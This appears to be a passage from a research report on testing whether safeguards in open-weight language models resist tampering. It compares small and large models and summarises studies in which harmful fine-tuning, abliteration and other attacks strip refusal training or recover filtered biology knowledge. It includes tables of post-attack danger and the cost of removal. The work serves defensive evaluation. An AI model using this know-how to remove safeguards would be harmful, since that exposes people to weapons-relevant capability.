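In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed about 550 papers that mention one of eight families of open models. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. About 67% of these 258 papers involved fine-tuning a model and 27% involved examining its internals, the two activities that tamper testing relies on most.

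The researchers also collected 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of them only through prompts. They found eight papers that involved fine-tuning a closed model through a company's service, but only in a separate search.

Miller and colleagues set aside papers that only prompted an open model before calculating the 67%, so it is not a share of all AI research. They also can't tell how many users of closed models wanted to do more than send prompts. But they found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service would not have been enough for most of the fine-tuning they counted in the work on open models.

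Cost is a second reason to use stand-ins. Most of the open models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to run on one chip or a small cluster. Few academic groups could afford to retrain a model with a trillion parameters, even if a company published its weights.

### Public test beds

Che and colleagues released the 64 unlearned models from their biology tests, so an attacker can check whether more unlearning gives more resistance and whether an attack on one method works on the others. The *Deep Ignorance* models let an attacker try to teach a model something it never learned. Rosati and colleagues needed both the filtered and the unfiltered versions for their rescaling experiment, and could download both.

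*TamperBench* provides shared software for testing new attacks on seven defences. The software also accepts locally stored models, so a company could run the public attacks on a private model and publish the scores, which would at least be comparable with other people's results.

Some test beds are too sensitive to share. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their protein models, the viral sequences they had withheld from training, or their fine-tuning code, although the largest model had only three billion parameters. A small model built for biology may be more useful to an attacker than a much larger chatbot, so a low parameter count doesn't make a model safe to release.

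Researchers who use small models often need a stand-in for the dangerous subject too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. In early experiments, smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that the exams could not show whether filtering worked. Applying such results to weapons knowledge in a leading model requires assuming that neither the model's size nor the subject changes the outcome.

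### Larger models become more dangerous without their safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger ordinary refusal training holds back in models of different sizes. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

D = (accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × (share of harmful biology requests it answers).

The safety gap is the change in D when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers removed them by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by abliteration, and tested compliance with 283 requests about biological weapons. These results for the Llama-3 family were calculated by multiplying the researchers' accuracy and compliance figures.

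| Parameters | D with safeguards | D after harmful fine-tuning | Safety gap after fine-tuning | D after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | not measured |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already answered 18% of the harmful requests before any attack. Testing only the released versions would have shown hardly any trend with size.

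In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap after harmful fine-tuning rose from −0.15 at 0.5 billion parameters to about 0.6 at 32 and 72 billion. The gap was negative for the smallest model because that model already answered most harmful requests, and fine-tuning made it worse at answering.

D is a rough measure, because a useless model that guessed every exam answer and complied with every request would score 0.25. The direction of the results is still believable, since larger models know more and abliteration made most of them comply almost every time. A small stand-in therefore understates the harm that a broken safeguard would allow in a large model.

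Results from a small model can also mislead testers about whether an attack works. Abliteration failed on the smallest Qwen model because the procedure found no suitable direction to remove, but it produced compliance rates of 98% to 100% on the versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. An attack that seems to ruin a small model may also leave a large one usable. Harmful fine-tuning cut the quality of answers to trivia questions from 0.80 to 0.58 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 on the 405-billion-parameter version.

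### How the cost of removal might grow

The safety gap measures the danger after an attack, not what the attack costs. A simple way to model the cost is a power law:

C = C₀ (N/N₀)ᵏ.

C₀ is the known cost of removing a safeguard from a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the predicted cost of removing the same safeguard from a model with N parameters. Suppose removal costs $200 at 7 billion parameters. At 70 billion, N/N₀ is 10, so the predicted cost is $2,000 if k = 1 and $20,000 if k = 2. If the starting cost is instead $50, as the lower estimate for *Deep Ignorance* suggests, both predictions fall to a quarter of those amounts. The value of k is an assumption until someone measures it, and it may vary with model size.

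The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the attacker needs the same number of tokens at every size, the cost grows in step with the model and k = 1. If the number of tokens grows as Nᵃ, then

k = 1 + a.

The question is therefore whether *a* is positive or negative. Larger models usually learn more from each example and know more about related subjects, which should make *a* negative. But a large model trained on filtered data can also be further behind its unfiltered equivalent than a small one is, so the attacker has more to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, contrary to the team's expectation. The larger models improved faster with each step but had much more to recover.

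### Measurements from 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 report enough to calculate k, at least for small models. The table compares the smallest and largest model sizes with usable figures. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Safeguard | Sizes compared | Training needed to undo it | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens | 0.9 |
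| The same, followed by RMU | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.17 to 0.15 million tokens | 0.9 |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens | 1.8 |
| Filtering out viral proteins | 150 million to 3 billion | 0.29–0.44 to 14–24 exaFLOPs | 1.2 to 1.5 |

The first three rows come from Glarou and Jaggi and the last from Maiwald and colleagues. k seems to depend on the safeguard. With ordinary filtering and RMU, a larger model takes more compute to attack only because each token takes more compute. Suppression during pretraining scales much better. Its true k may be a little higher than 1.8, because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. For models up to 521 million parameters, which all had the same setting, k is about 1.9.

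These figures are all uncertain. The language models cover less than a tenfold range of sizes, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and filter. Their results also don't follow a single power law very well. Extrapolating from the models with 150 and 650 million parameters would have predicted roughly 40 to 80 exaFLOPs of compute at 3 billion parameters, but the measured amount was 14 to 24.

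Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite trend to Maiwald and colleagues. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger models needed more as a share of pretraining tokens. Much of this conflict comes from how the two groups trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so pretraining compute grew roughly as N², and a falling share of it means only that k is below 2. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of text at every size, so a rising share means that k is above 1. A value between 1 and 2 would fit both results.

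For ordinary refusal training, k seems to be close to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues stopped their harmful fine-tuning automatically once it no longer helped, which took 10 steps for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 20 for the 405-billion-parameter one. That implies a k of about 1.1, although the largest model needed a different training set-up, and fewer steps might have been enough for either model. For abliteration, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that a small number of tries worked across the model sizes it tested.

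All these figures describe only the attacks that the researchers tried. A more efficient attack would lower C₀, and if its advantage grew with model size, it would also lower k.

### Refuting a method and certifying a model

If a developer claims that a training method makes language models tamper-resistant, breaking one small model is enough to refute that general claim. The result is especially persuasive when the attack, like query-key rescaling, depends on something larger models share.

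The developer can reply, sometimes correctly, that the method works better on larger models. A tester who had tried suppression only at Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model size would have found it about 3 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, instead of the 20 times found at a larger size. But the developer should have to show this trend across several sizes and let outsiders attack the model at each size.

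Tests on small models can even rank two methods in the wrong order. At 113 million parameters, filtering followed by RMU took slightly more tokens to undo (0.17 million) than token filtering, which removes individual words instead of whole documents (0.16 million). At 521 million parameters, token filtering took more, at 0.18 million against 0.16 million. These differences are small, but at 1.8 billion parameters Rathi and Radford found that undoing their strongest form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

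Good results on a stand-in are much weaker evidence about a particular large model, because they don't always carry over even between models of the same size. The tuning that made Booster effective against *TamperBench*'s weak attack on Qwen3-8B only lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The developers' own later training also affected the two families differently. After tampering, the finished Qwen3 models were usually somewhat less harmful than the base models, while the finished Llama-3 models were usually more harmful.

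Extrapolating the cost to a larger model adds a further error. Suppose a developer uses the safeguard that cost $200 to remove at 7 billion parameters on a private model with 700 billion. The predicted cost of removal is about $13,000 with k = 0.9 and about $800,000 with k = 1.8. Both values of k come from the table above, so a developer who had tested only at 7 billion parameters could not tell which prediction was closer. Even with measurements at several small sizes, the developer would have to extrapolate a long way.

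A developer could use small open models to narrow down what testers need to try on its large private one. It would publish versions of the safeguard at three or four sizes, let anyone attack them for several months, and use the results to predict how well the safeguard would hold on the large model. A few teams with full access to that model in a secured setting would then try the most successful attacks, along with new ones designed for it. If the safeguard took much less effort to break than predicted, the developer would know that the small models had been poor stand-ins. If it held, the claim that it resists tampering would rest on attacks against the large model itself.
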